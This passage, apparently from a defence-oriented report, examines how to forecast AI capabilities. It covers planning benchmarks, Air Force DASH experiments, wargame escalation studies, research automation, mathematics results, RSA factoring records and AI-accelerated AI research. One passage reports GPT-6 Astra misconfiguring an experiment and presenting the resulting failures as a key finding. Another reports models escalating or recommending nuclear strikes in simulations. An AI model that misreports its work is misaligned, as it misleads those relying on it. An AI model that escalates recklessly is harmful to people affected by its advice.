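| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.2% | 44.4% | 50.6 | 73.8 |

For Qwen3 32B, reasoning raised the success rate sixfold and doubled the progress score. The success rate is the stricter measure and exaggerates the gain, but the gain is large on both. The progress score is also an unreliable guide to the success rate. GPT-4.1 without reasoning had almost the same progress score as Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning (73.7), but succeeded on only 31.7 per cent of tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini had a much lower progress score than GPT-4.1 but succeeded slightly more often.

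The new training method best explains the jump. GPT-4.1 came out seven months after o1-preview, yet it solved only 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' problems, because OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length. The apparent leap from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 therefore mostly reflects the difference between two training methods. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compared reasoning and conventional versions of the same underlying models on four puzzles. On moderately hard puzzles, the reasoning versions did better even when the conventional ones could use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. The reasoning versions had no advantage on easy puzzles, and both versions scored zero on the hardest ones.

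Some of those zeros, which Shojaee and colleagues interpret as a collapse of reasoning, result from the puzzles themselves. The Tower of Hanoi takes $2^n - 1$ moves with $n$ disks, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the plan. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right would solve the puzzle 77 per cent of the time with 8 disks, 36 per cent with 10 and 2 per cent with 12. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that some of the test's other problems had no solution. Neither point explains why the models wrote less as they approached the collapse.

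Writing out the steps seems to matter more for planning than model size. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested how many steps models could look ahead in a path-finding problem without writing anything down. A network with 1.6 million parameters managed three steps, and GPT-5.4 managed seven. Models trained to write out each step learned to look ahead 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

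Scores on the ordinary PlanBench problems were already rising fast, so a forecast extrapolated from 2024 would have been late but not badly wrong. Extrapolation would have failed on the disguised problems. That test had 600 questions, enough to detect small gains, but scores hardly rose until the training method changed. This was an emergent ability by the usual definition, though it came from a new kind of training rather than from scale. Progress among reasoning models has since been more gradual, as the three Gemini results show.

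Even a steady rise in the total can hide a part of planning that isn't improving. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question. The pattern of right and wrong answers fitted best if success requires two abilities at once:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

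Here $\sigma$ is again an S-shaped function, each $\theta$ is a model's ability and each $b$ is a question's difficulty. The first ability, working out whether an action is possible and what it changes, improved with model size and longer reasoning. The second, judging which situations are reachable and what every route to the goal must pass through, barely changed. If the second factor stays at 0.3, raising the first from 0.5 to 0.95 lifts accuracy from 15 to 28.5 per cent, and accuracy can never exceed 30 per cent.

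The evidence for two abilities is modest, since the two-ability model predicted 86.1 per cent of held-out answers correctly and the one-ability model 84.7 per cent. Judging what is reachable may also no longer be a bottleneck for frontier models. But staff officers have to make this judgement constantly, and the reasoning models of 2024 were poor at a related task. Given 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, o1-preview labelled 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

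### Drafting courses of action

The US Air Force has tested AI tools on staff work in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, in 2025, human staff and software proposed ways to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The staff wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which Breaking Defense (2025) calculated as a 400-fold difference in rate. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*.

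According to an Air Force account published by Air University, the software was about as accurate as humans after two weeks of development, and a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. DASH-2 therefore provided some evidence about quality, though its main finding was about speed.

Generating options quickly is less useful when somebody has to check them for subtle errors. If an officer needs five minutes to check each option, ten options take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the human staff spent writing theirs. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, and one officer would need more than 500 hours to check either set. Staff planning has no equivalent of VAL to do the checking.

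DASH-3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, put more weight on quality. Tools from six developers and human planners from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as rerouting aircraft after damage to a base and defending a disabled ship, according to Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners in Advanced Battle Management* (2026). Nellis Air Force Base reports that the best tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of those plans were viable and tactically valid. Humans took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

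This is the strongest result in favour of AI staff planning, and the gap is too large to dismiss. But it compares the best of the machines with typical human performance. Suppose six tools each had a true validity rate of 85 per cent and judges assessed 30 plans from each. Luck alone would raise the best tool's score to about 93 per cent on average. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that the scenario also went beyond what Air Force training usually covers. This may have lowered the human score. A viable plan is one that could work, which is a lower standard than being good or surviving an enemy's response.

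The two experiments don't establish a trend, because the problems changed between them and the tools were vendors' products rather than successive versions of one model. The rise from "on par" to twice the human rate may reflect problems that were harder for the humans as much as better software.

### Choosing against an opponent

Most tests of strategic choice measure a model's preferences rather than its skill. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The score records which option a model prefers. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 tended to escalate, while Claude, GPT and some others tended to reduce conflict, according to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond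 to a Foreign Policy Decision*. The results are useful for spotting bias, but they don't show which models chose well, because escalation is sometimes the right choice and the benchmark has no answer key.

CSIS has rerun the benchmark on newer models, including one from DeepSeek, so it is the closest thing to a repeated test in this area. But even a long series of results would show only whether models were becoming more or less hawkish.

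Wargames add an opponent. In a 2024 study summarised by Stanford HAI, five models played nations in a simulated crisis, and researchers scored how far they escalated. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight copies of a model, each representing a different country, chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), frontier models led opposing sides in nuclear crises over many turns. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield, and models under pressure reduced their violence but never made concessions, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

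Few studies compare models with humans. Payne describes an earlier study in which models and national security experts faced the same US–China crisis. The models were considerably more aggressive and more easily swayed by how the researchers framed the scenario. The difference from expert opinion is a better indicator of decision quality than an escalation score, but it doesn't establish whether the models or the experts made better decisions.

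Many of these results also depend on details unrelated to strategy. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the tenth round of a fictional dispute with a country that had no nuclear weapons. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English, though only the language of the prompt changed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites other work in which running the same prompt again changed the decision, so it repeats each question and shuffles the answers. Scoring is also a problem in Touchent's game, because a launch eliminates the opponent and ends the game. A model that recommends one may be showing terrible judgment or playing to win under the rules it was given.

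An adaptive opponent makes progress hard to measure even when a game has a clear winner. In the simplest rating system, the chance that player A beats player B depends only on the difference between their abilities:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

If both sides adopt better models and gain equally, the win rate stays at 50 per cent. A single rating also fails when strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An opponent who studies a model's habits may find a strategy that beats it every time, even if the model has a high average against everyone else.

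### What a usable trend would need

No usable trend exists for military planning. Scores on formal planning tests are not a substitute, because in those tests the situation is fully described, actions always have their specified effects and no opponent tries to make the plan fail. Models also still show poor judgment on open-ended work, which is another reason not to assume that skill at formal planning will transfer to military planning.

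Measuring a trend in planning skill would require a fixed set of secret scenarios. Each new generation of models would attempt them with the same tools and token budget, and human staffs would attempt them too. Several officers should grade each plan without knowing who or what wrote it. The organisers should publish how often the officers agree, because the grades can't measure progress in machine plans if the officers can't agree even on human ones. The organisers should report results for typical tools as well as the best.

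The organisers should then test the plans in simulation against a fixed set of opponents, so that results are comparable from year to year, and against human teams free to look for weaknesses. They would need about 190 independent games to distinguish a true win rate of 60 per cent from one of 50 per cent with reasonable confidence. They would also need to test at least three or four generations of models and record any change in training method, because PlanBench shows that a trend from before such a change is a poor guide to results after it. The Air Force could start by keeping the DASH-3 problems secret and running them again on each year's tools.

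## Research skills

AI models have proved famous conjectures in mathematics this year, yet they still fail at research tasks that the staff of a small institute do regularly. The main difference between these tasks is how quickly and easily someone can check the answer. Continuous measures of progress exist for work that a computer can check, and some have risen very fast. When an expert has to judge the work, the scores are hard to interpret and go back only months.

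### Work that a computer can check

Making a program run faster is a convenient test of research skill because anyone can time the result. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to speed up training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speedup therefore doubled roughly four times in 11 months, or about once every 2.7 months.

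The same results look much less dramatic in minutes. If the original code took an hour, the older model would cut that to 20 minutes and the newer model to just over a minute. The older model would save 40 minutes and the newer one only about 19 more, which suggests that little is left to gain, even though the speedup multiple suggests explosive progress. Both measures are valid, but a developer who wants to run as many experiments as possible on a fixed number of chips should care about the multiple, while someone waiting for a single result should care about the minutes.

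Models usually do research alongside people, so METR has also tried to measure how much they help. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

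This was a pilot with one task, and the figure compares two AI models rather than work with and without AI. It also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the gain from working on the script grows with the fifth root of the time spent, a person who works 1.8 times as fast would finish the eight hours with a result only 12 per cent better.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't has become difficult. A METR experiment found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 per cent slower in the first half of 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR tried again with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the tools look less useful than they were. The pilot avoided this problem by giving every participant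 some AI model.

If AI is speeding up research, public records of discoveries should show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found a sharp acceleration in reports of software vulnerabilities. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up too, though METR found that harder to measure. But METR saw no clear change of pace in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including a chess program and a contest to train a small language model quickly.

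METR calls this somewhat of a puzzle and offers several possible reasons. People may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities, some kinds of problem may be easier for models, and AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret. Another likely reason is that experts have already competed for years over the public records. A model that makes ordinary code 52 times as fast may speed up such heavily optimised code by only a few per cent. An analyst who watches only public records could therefore be slow to notice progress inside the companies.

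### Work that needs judgment

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimisation tasks and are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. But they remain much weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

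Designing an evaluation is a fair test of research skill because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and how a result might mislead. But if each design is scored only as useful or not, a count of zero doesn't show how close the models came. Rating each design would give a forecaster more information, provided the staff agreed on the ratings.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It graded the results against a list of requirements and gave partial credit. A score of 100 per cent means Epoch would be content to automate the task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent.

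Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't put the models 65 per cent of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Such a mistake would waste the experiment and might mislead anyone who relied on it.

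The number of tasks a model can take over may rise much more suddenly than its average score because, as with exact-match scoring, a task counts only if every requirement is met. A model that independently meets each of ten requirements 65 per cent of the time would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts, but at 90 per cent it would do so about one time in three. If the model always meets the same six or seven requirements and never the rest, a rising average may be of little use in predicting when it will meet them all.

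Epoch removed a basic charting task, which it has partly automated, because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but it also makes the average score rise more slowly than ability does.

The newest models haven't changed the overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general capability, so a high rank on it is not enough to show that a model can do Epoch's work.

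Even in programming, work that passes an automatic check may not satisfy an expert. One of the studies listed in METR's *Notes* found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed a benchmark's tests. Performance on loosely defined work is improving, however. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Skills in such work may continue to lag because reinforcement learning suits them less well, but there is no sign of a fixed limit.

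### Thirty-two problems in six months

Open problems in mathematics are another all-or-nothing test, since a proof with one unrepaired gap doesn't solve the problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked these problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The 32 were resolved during a wave of AI results that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

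Steady gains in ability could produce a wave like this. Suppose each problem has a fixed difficulty, and a model solves it once the model's ability $\theta$ exceeds that difficulty. If ability rises at a constant rate $v$, the number of problems solved by time $t$ is

$$S(t) = n\,F(\theta_0 + vt)$$

where $n$ is the number of problems on the list and $F$ is the share of them with a difficulty below the given level. The rate of new solutions depends on how many problems lie just above the model's current ability, as well as on $v$. In the following invented example, 100 problems follow a bell curve of difficulty, and ability rises by one standard deviation every half-year:

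| Half-year | Ability relative to the median problem | New solutions | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 34 | 50 |
| 4 | +1 | 34 | 84 |
| 5 | +2 | 14 | 98 |

The number of new solutions rises from 2 to 34 within a year and later falls, although ability improves at the same pace throughout. The number falls because fewer unsolved problems remain, so the fall doesn't indicate a slowdown in AI.

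Real lists of unsolved math problems probably make the start of the wave more abrupt. Mathematicians have failed to solve every problem on them, so few entries are easy by human standards. A model can improve for years below that level without solving any of them.

Companies also decide when to run the models and when to publish, so solutions that appear together may have become possible at different times. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released results on 372 of them on a single day in October. About 63 per cent of those results were full solutions, or 6 per cent of the problems posed. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at 100 to 1,000 dollars.

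In an August study, METR looked at five established lists of problems and found that AI had helped solve just three of the problems in 2026, which it considered weak evidence of acceleration. Other signs were stronger. Models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and monthly preprints in combinatorics roughly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. Preprint counts measure quantity rather than quality, but an analyst who combined them with results on easier problems would have had more warning than one who counted famous solutions.

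A count of full solutions can't show whether ability rose steadily or jumped. A better test would be to give the 32 problems to models from a year or two earlier, with a large budget and many attempts. Those models finished training before the solutions appeared, so they could not have memorised the answers. If each generation solved a few more problems, or proved more special cases, that would support a steady rise. The jump would be real if every model before some date failed at everything, whatever the budget, and the next one solved a third of the list.

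The order in which problems were solved would also help distinguish steady gains from a new method. With steady gains, AI should mostly solve the easier problems first, whereas a new method might make one family of problems solvable regardless of difficulty. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. This doesn't fit a simple version of the second explanation, in which AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

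The military value of this work is less clear. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them.

### Factoring records and 1024-bit keys

Factoring large numbers has a military use because it can break RSA encryption. Each RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can recover the primes can impersonate the key's owner and, in many older systems, read recorded messages.

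The public record for factoring one of the RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. It was broken twice in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs) and used otherwise idle machines.

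The best method known before these records for numbers of this size is the number field sieve. The work it needs for a number $n$ grows roughly as

$$W(n) \approx \exp\!\left[1.923\,(\ln n)^{1/3}(\ln\ln n)^{2/3}\right]$$

| Size of number | Work compared with the 829-bit record |
|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | 7 |
| 1024 bits | 200 |
| 2048 bits | 200 billion |

By this formula, breaking a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the September record. The formula leaves out memory and other practical limits, but a well-funded state could probably manage an increase of that size. Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets. The US standards agency NIST stopped approving new signatures with keys of this length after 2013, so the main danger is to old equipment and to messages that an adversary recorded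 years ago. Breaking a 2048-bit key would take about a billion times more work than breaking a 1024-bit key, too large an increase for faster software alone to offset.

Before September, no progress had been recorded for six years. Yet the agents succeeded by improving the implementation of a known approach, which skilled people with enough time and hardware might have done earlier. A lack of recorded progress can mean that few people are trying. AI makes expert effort easier to obtain, and the effect may be largest where a known method still needs tedious engineering. An analyst looking for the next surprise of this kind could begin with attacks that experts consider possible but too laborious.

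### When AI speeds up AI research

A model that is good at AI research can make the next model arrive sooner, which skill at hacking or planning doesn't do by itself. This changes the rate of the trend that a forecaster is extrapolating. It also affects the other skills, because better general models tend to be better at those too.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if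 the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, METR found that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the effects of the different causes add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

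Researchers may be getting much more help than a doubling suggests. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the growth rate of effective compute, which is the sum of $g_C$ for training compute and $g_S$ for software efficiency. To double that rate while $g_C$ stays the same, software progress has to speed up by a factor of

$$\frac{2(g_C+g_S)-g_C}{g_S} = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_S}$$

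This comes to 3 if compute and software previously contributed equally, and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as software. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Software progress depends on both researchers' work and the compute available for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that progress scales with the square root of each, researchers have to become four to nine times as productive to make software progress two to three times as fast. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. The result is very sensitive to the assumed exponent. To make software progress 2.5 times as fast, researchers would have to be about four times as productive if the exponent on labour is 0.7, and about 21 times if it is 0.3.

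What happens next depends on whether the acceleration compounds. In the following invented example, progress is measured in years at the old pace. In the last column the pace starts at twice the old one and doubles again with every four years' worth of progress:

| Years from now | Pace returns to the old one | Pace stays at double | Pace keeps compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
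| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.8 |

After six months, the last two columns differ by only a tenth, which no current benchmark could detect reliably. After two years, they differ by nearly three years' worth of progress. Unchecked, the last column would grow without limit before the end of the third year, though shortages of compute, slow experiments or a lack of good ideas would presumably intervene at some point. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

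This can happen without any model abruptly acquiring a new ability. Each model could be slightly better than the last on every continuous measure, and a forecast that assumed a constant rate of progress would still fall further behind every year.

### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can therefore see METR's conclusion but not most of the reasons for it, including why it attributes so much of the acceleration to AI. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

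The public evidence supports a weaker claim. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about Mythos Preview, raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its own internal benchmarks. The essay also suggests that an unusually large model caused the spring jump, in which case later models might return to a slower pace. METR's conclusion about compute now makes that explanation look weaker.

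Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at released models could still argue that there was one step up at Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but an analyst studying a foreign company would normally have only the released ones.

The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, where models have improved most. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on that kind of test. Epoch AI also has little data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. Even so, a doubling on well-specified tasks is compatible with much slower progress in choosing what to study.

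Evidence from employees is no firmer. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in productivity is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report, but people are poor judges of such gains. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and concluded that its results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic's engineers also produce eight times as much code as they used to, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

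A capability threshold can turn this uncertainty into an apparent jump. Anthropic's safety policy gives special weight to a doubling of the pace of progress if AI is plausibly responsible. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2, while its private estimate was just below 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When the interval is as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, the date a company announces it has passed 2 is weak evidence of when its research sped up.

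Some of the errors have been underestimates. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The public evidence as a whole makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but its size is uncertain, and nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it will compound.

A weapons laboratory would gain less from the same models, because much of its work happens outside a computer. If manufacturing and field trials take up half of a project's time and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the project would finish about 1.8 times as fast. Even better models could at most double the pace unless they also shortened manufacturing or the trials.

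## What each reading implies for a defence forecast

If a skill improves steadily, an analyst can estimate when models will have it. If it appears in some training runs but not others, the analyst can only estimate the probability that a model will have it. Even a skill that improves steadily may be useless until it passes some threshold, and the pace of improvement can change.

The analyst should define the outcome before deciding which case applies. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, so a new model can look like a leap on one measure and a small step on another. The question "When will a rival have advanced cyber capability?" therefore has no clear answer, so the analyst should instead ask one that does, such as "When will a model complete this kind of intrusion half the time for under 1,000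 dollars?"

### A skill that improves predictably

For a skill of this kind, the analyst needs a continuous score, such as a time horizon, from a fixed set of tasks with the same tools and budget each time. If the horizon is $h_0$ today and doubles every $\tau$ months, the time until it reaches $h^*$ is

$$T = \tau \log_2 \frac{h^*}{h_0}$$

A planner might want to know when models will go from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November to 167 hours, which METR counts as a working month. That takes $\log_2(167/27) \approx 2.6$ doublings, or about 9 months at the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling. If progress returned to the older pace of 7 months per doubling, it would take about 18 months. The milestone would therefore arrive between about September 2027 and June 2028. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put it between mid-2028 and mid-2031,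 so the latest date in the new range is about the earliest in the old one.

What the planner means by a month of work can matter more than the pace:

| Outcome | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long benchmark tasks, 50% success | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Month-long benchmark tasks, 80% success | 4.9 | 18 months | 35 months |
| Month-long tasks from ordinary work, 80% success | 10 | 36 months | 70 months |

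The middle row assumes that the 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon, as METR found in 2025. The bottom row also assumes that horizons on ordinary work stay 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, the gap that Naam inferred for OpenAI. If that gap is widening, as Naam believes, the bottom row overestimates AI progress.

METR's human timings also come from people who are new to the project. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer 167 hours might take an insider 9 to 33 hours. The insider's time is the better comparison for a headquarters that hopes to replace experienced staff, and the newcomer's is better for an attacker in an unfamiliar network.

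The warning time from this kind of forecast is the period it covers minus any delay in measurement. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, does not test every notable one, and sometimes publishes results much later. At the current pace, after a two-month delay the best time horizon would already be nearly 50% longer than the latest published figure. The forecast usually fails gradually, as results drift away from the trend line, so an analyst who checks it often can correct it.

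### A steady skill with an all-or-nothing threshold

Some operations fail unless every step works. The analyst then needs two measurements, partial progress and the rate of complete success over many attempts, and a commander has to decide what success rate the operation requires. If steps are independent and the error rate per step halves every $\tau$ months, the time between the first detectable successes and the required rate is roughly

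$$W = \tau \log_2 \frac{\ln s_1}{\ln s_2}$$

where $s_1$ is the smallest success rate the test can register and $s_2$ is the rate required. The length of the operation cancels out. With a requirement of 50 per cent, the warning is:

| Attempts per model | Smallest detectable success rate | Warning at 3.6 months per halving | Warning at 7 months per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6 months | 12 months |
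| 100 | 1% | 10 months | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 15 months | 28 months |

Raising the number of attempts from 100 to 100,000 gains less than five extra months at the current pace. Going from 50 to 95 per cent success takes another 13 or 14 months, so a forecast should give a separate range of dates for each level of reliability. An intelligence service that can easily retry an attack may find a model useful more than a year before a commander who gets only one chance.

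The forecast fails when one step is much harder than the others, because complete successes can stay at zero until a model gets past that step. A forecast that assumed equally hard steps would have missed the sudden change on AISI's Zero Energy range.

### A skill that arrives abruptly

If chance in training decides whether a model acquires a skill, the analyst should test every important release, from several developers, and forecast a probability per release. Suppose each new model has a 20 per cent chance of gaining the skill, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the next three has it is

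$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

That probability is the forecast, and turning it into a date would be misleading. The chance that the skill has appeared passes one half at the fourth release and 90 per cent only at the eleventh, yet the next release is the most likely to be the first with the skill.

An analyst could estimate the 20 per cent by counting how often earlier releases brought a comparable skill. But if two in ten did, the 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate runs from about 3 to 56 per cent, so the chance of the skill appearing within three releases could be anywhere from 7 to 91 per cent. The rate may also rise as models improve, as it did in the experiments that repeated training with different seeds. If it rises from 10 to 20 to 40 per cent over three releases, the chance of the skill appearing is 57 per cent, and about half of that comes from the third release.

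Defenders get no warning before the first model with the skill exists. They have only the time between a developer's first tests and the model's release, plus the time others take to catch up, which AISI puts at 4 to 7 months for open-weight models in cyber. The worst failure is a skill that nobody tested for. CSET tells policymakers in its explainer on emergent abilities that nobody can predict a capability they did not think to measure.

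### A trend whose rate changes

Here the analyst has to track the level of capability, the pace of improvement and anything likely to change that pace. One sign of a change is METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The next table starts from a 3.6-month doubling time and varies what happens afterwards.

| Change in pace | Time for 2.6 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
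|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 10.3 months | 57 months |
| No change | 9.5 months | 36 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 8.7 months | 23 months |

If the pace changes moderately, a forecast of two or three doublings stays roughly accurate, while a forecast of ten is off by a year or more in either direction. But an official preparing a budget two years ahead needs a forecast of nearly seven doublings at the current pace, which would lengthen horizons about a hundredfold.

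It's better to give such an official a few scenarios with probabilities attached. An analyst might put 60 per cent on the current pace, 30 per cent on a return to doubling every 7 months and 10 per cent on something faster. The chance of a month-long horizon by the end of 2027 is then 70 per cent, since only the 7-month scenario misses that date. The forecast should have an expiry date and a rule for replacing it early, such as when a new model falls outside the scenarios' range. Even so, a single release may be the only warning. AISI's cyber trend lasted about two months before two new models broke it.

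### Telling the cases apart

No single observation settles which case an analyst is dealing with, because each has at least one other explanation.

| Observation | Case it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit rises while complete successes stay at zero | A steady skill approaching a threshold | Models are learning the easy steps and one hard step remains |
| Rare successes under repeated sampling become more common with each model | A steady skill that a small test would miss | A few easy tasks, or cheating |
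| Checkpoints or training runs of the same model differ widely | An abrupt skill | Too few attempts, or extra training on that skill |
| Several forecasts in a row miss in the same direction | A change of pace | One faulty measurement behind all the forecasts |

Repeated sampling is probably the most useful of these, because an analyst can do it before the skill matters. If the success rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 to one in 100 over three models, the skill is probably not emerging abruptly. If thousands of attempts all fail and the next model succeeds every time, the skill either emerged abruptly or was blocked by one hard step, and scoring with partial credit may show which.

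Runs of errors in the same direction need more careful interpretation. Five unbiased and independent forecasts would all miss in the same direction about 6 per cent of the time, but forecasters who use the same benchmark are not independent. Forecasters can also declare an error too soon. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* judged its own forecast too low based on one METR estimate, whose 95 per cent interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, METR's results were close to that forecast, although the tasks had changed. The CSET explainer describes a run that ended quickly. In 2021, forecasters badly underestimated benchmark scores for 2022, but their forecasts the next year were much more accurate.

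### From modest results to modest expectations

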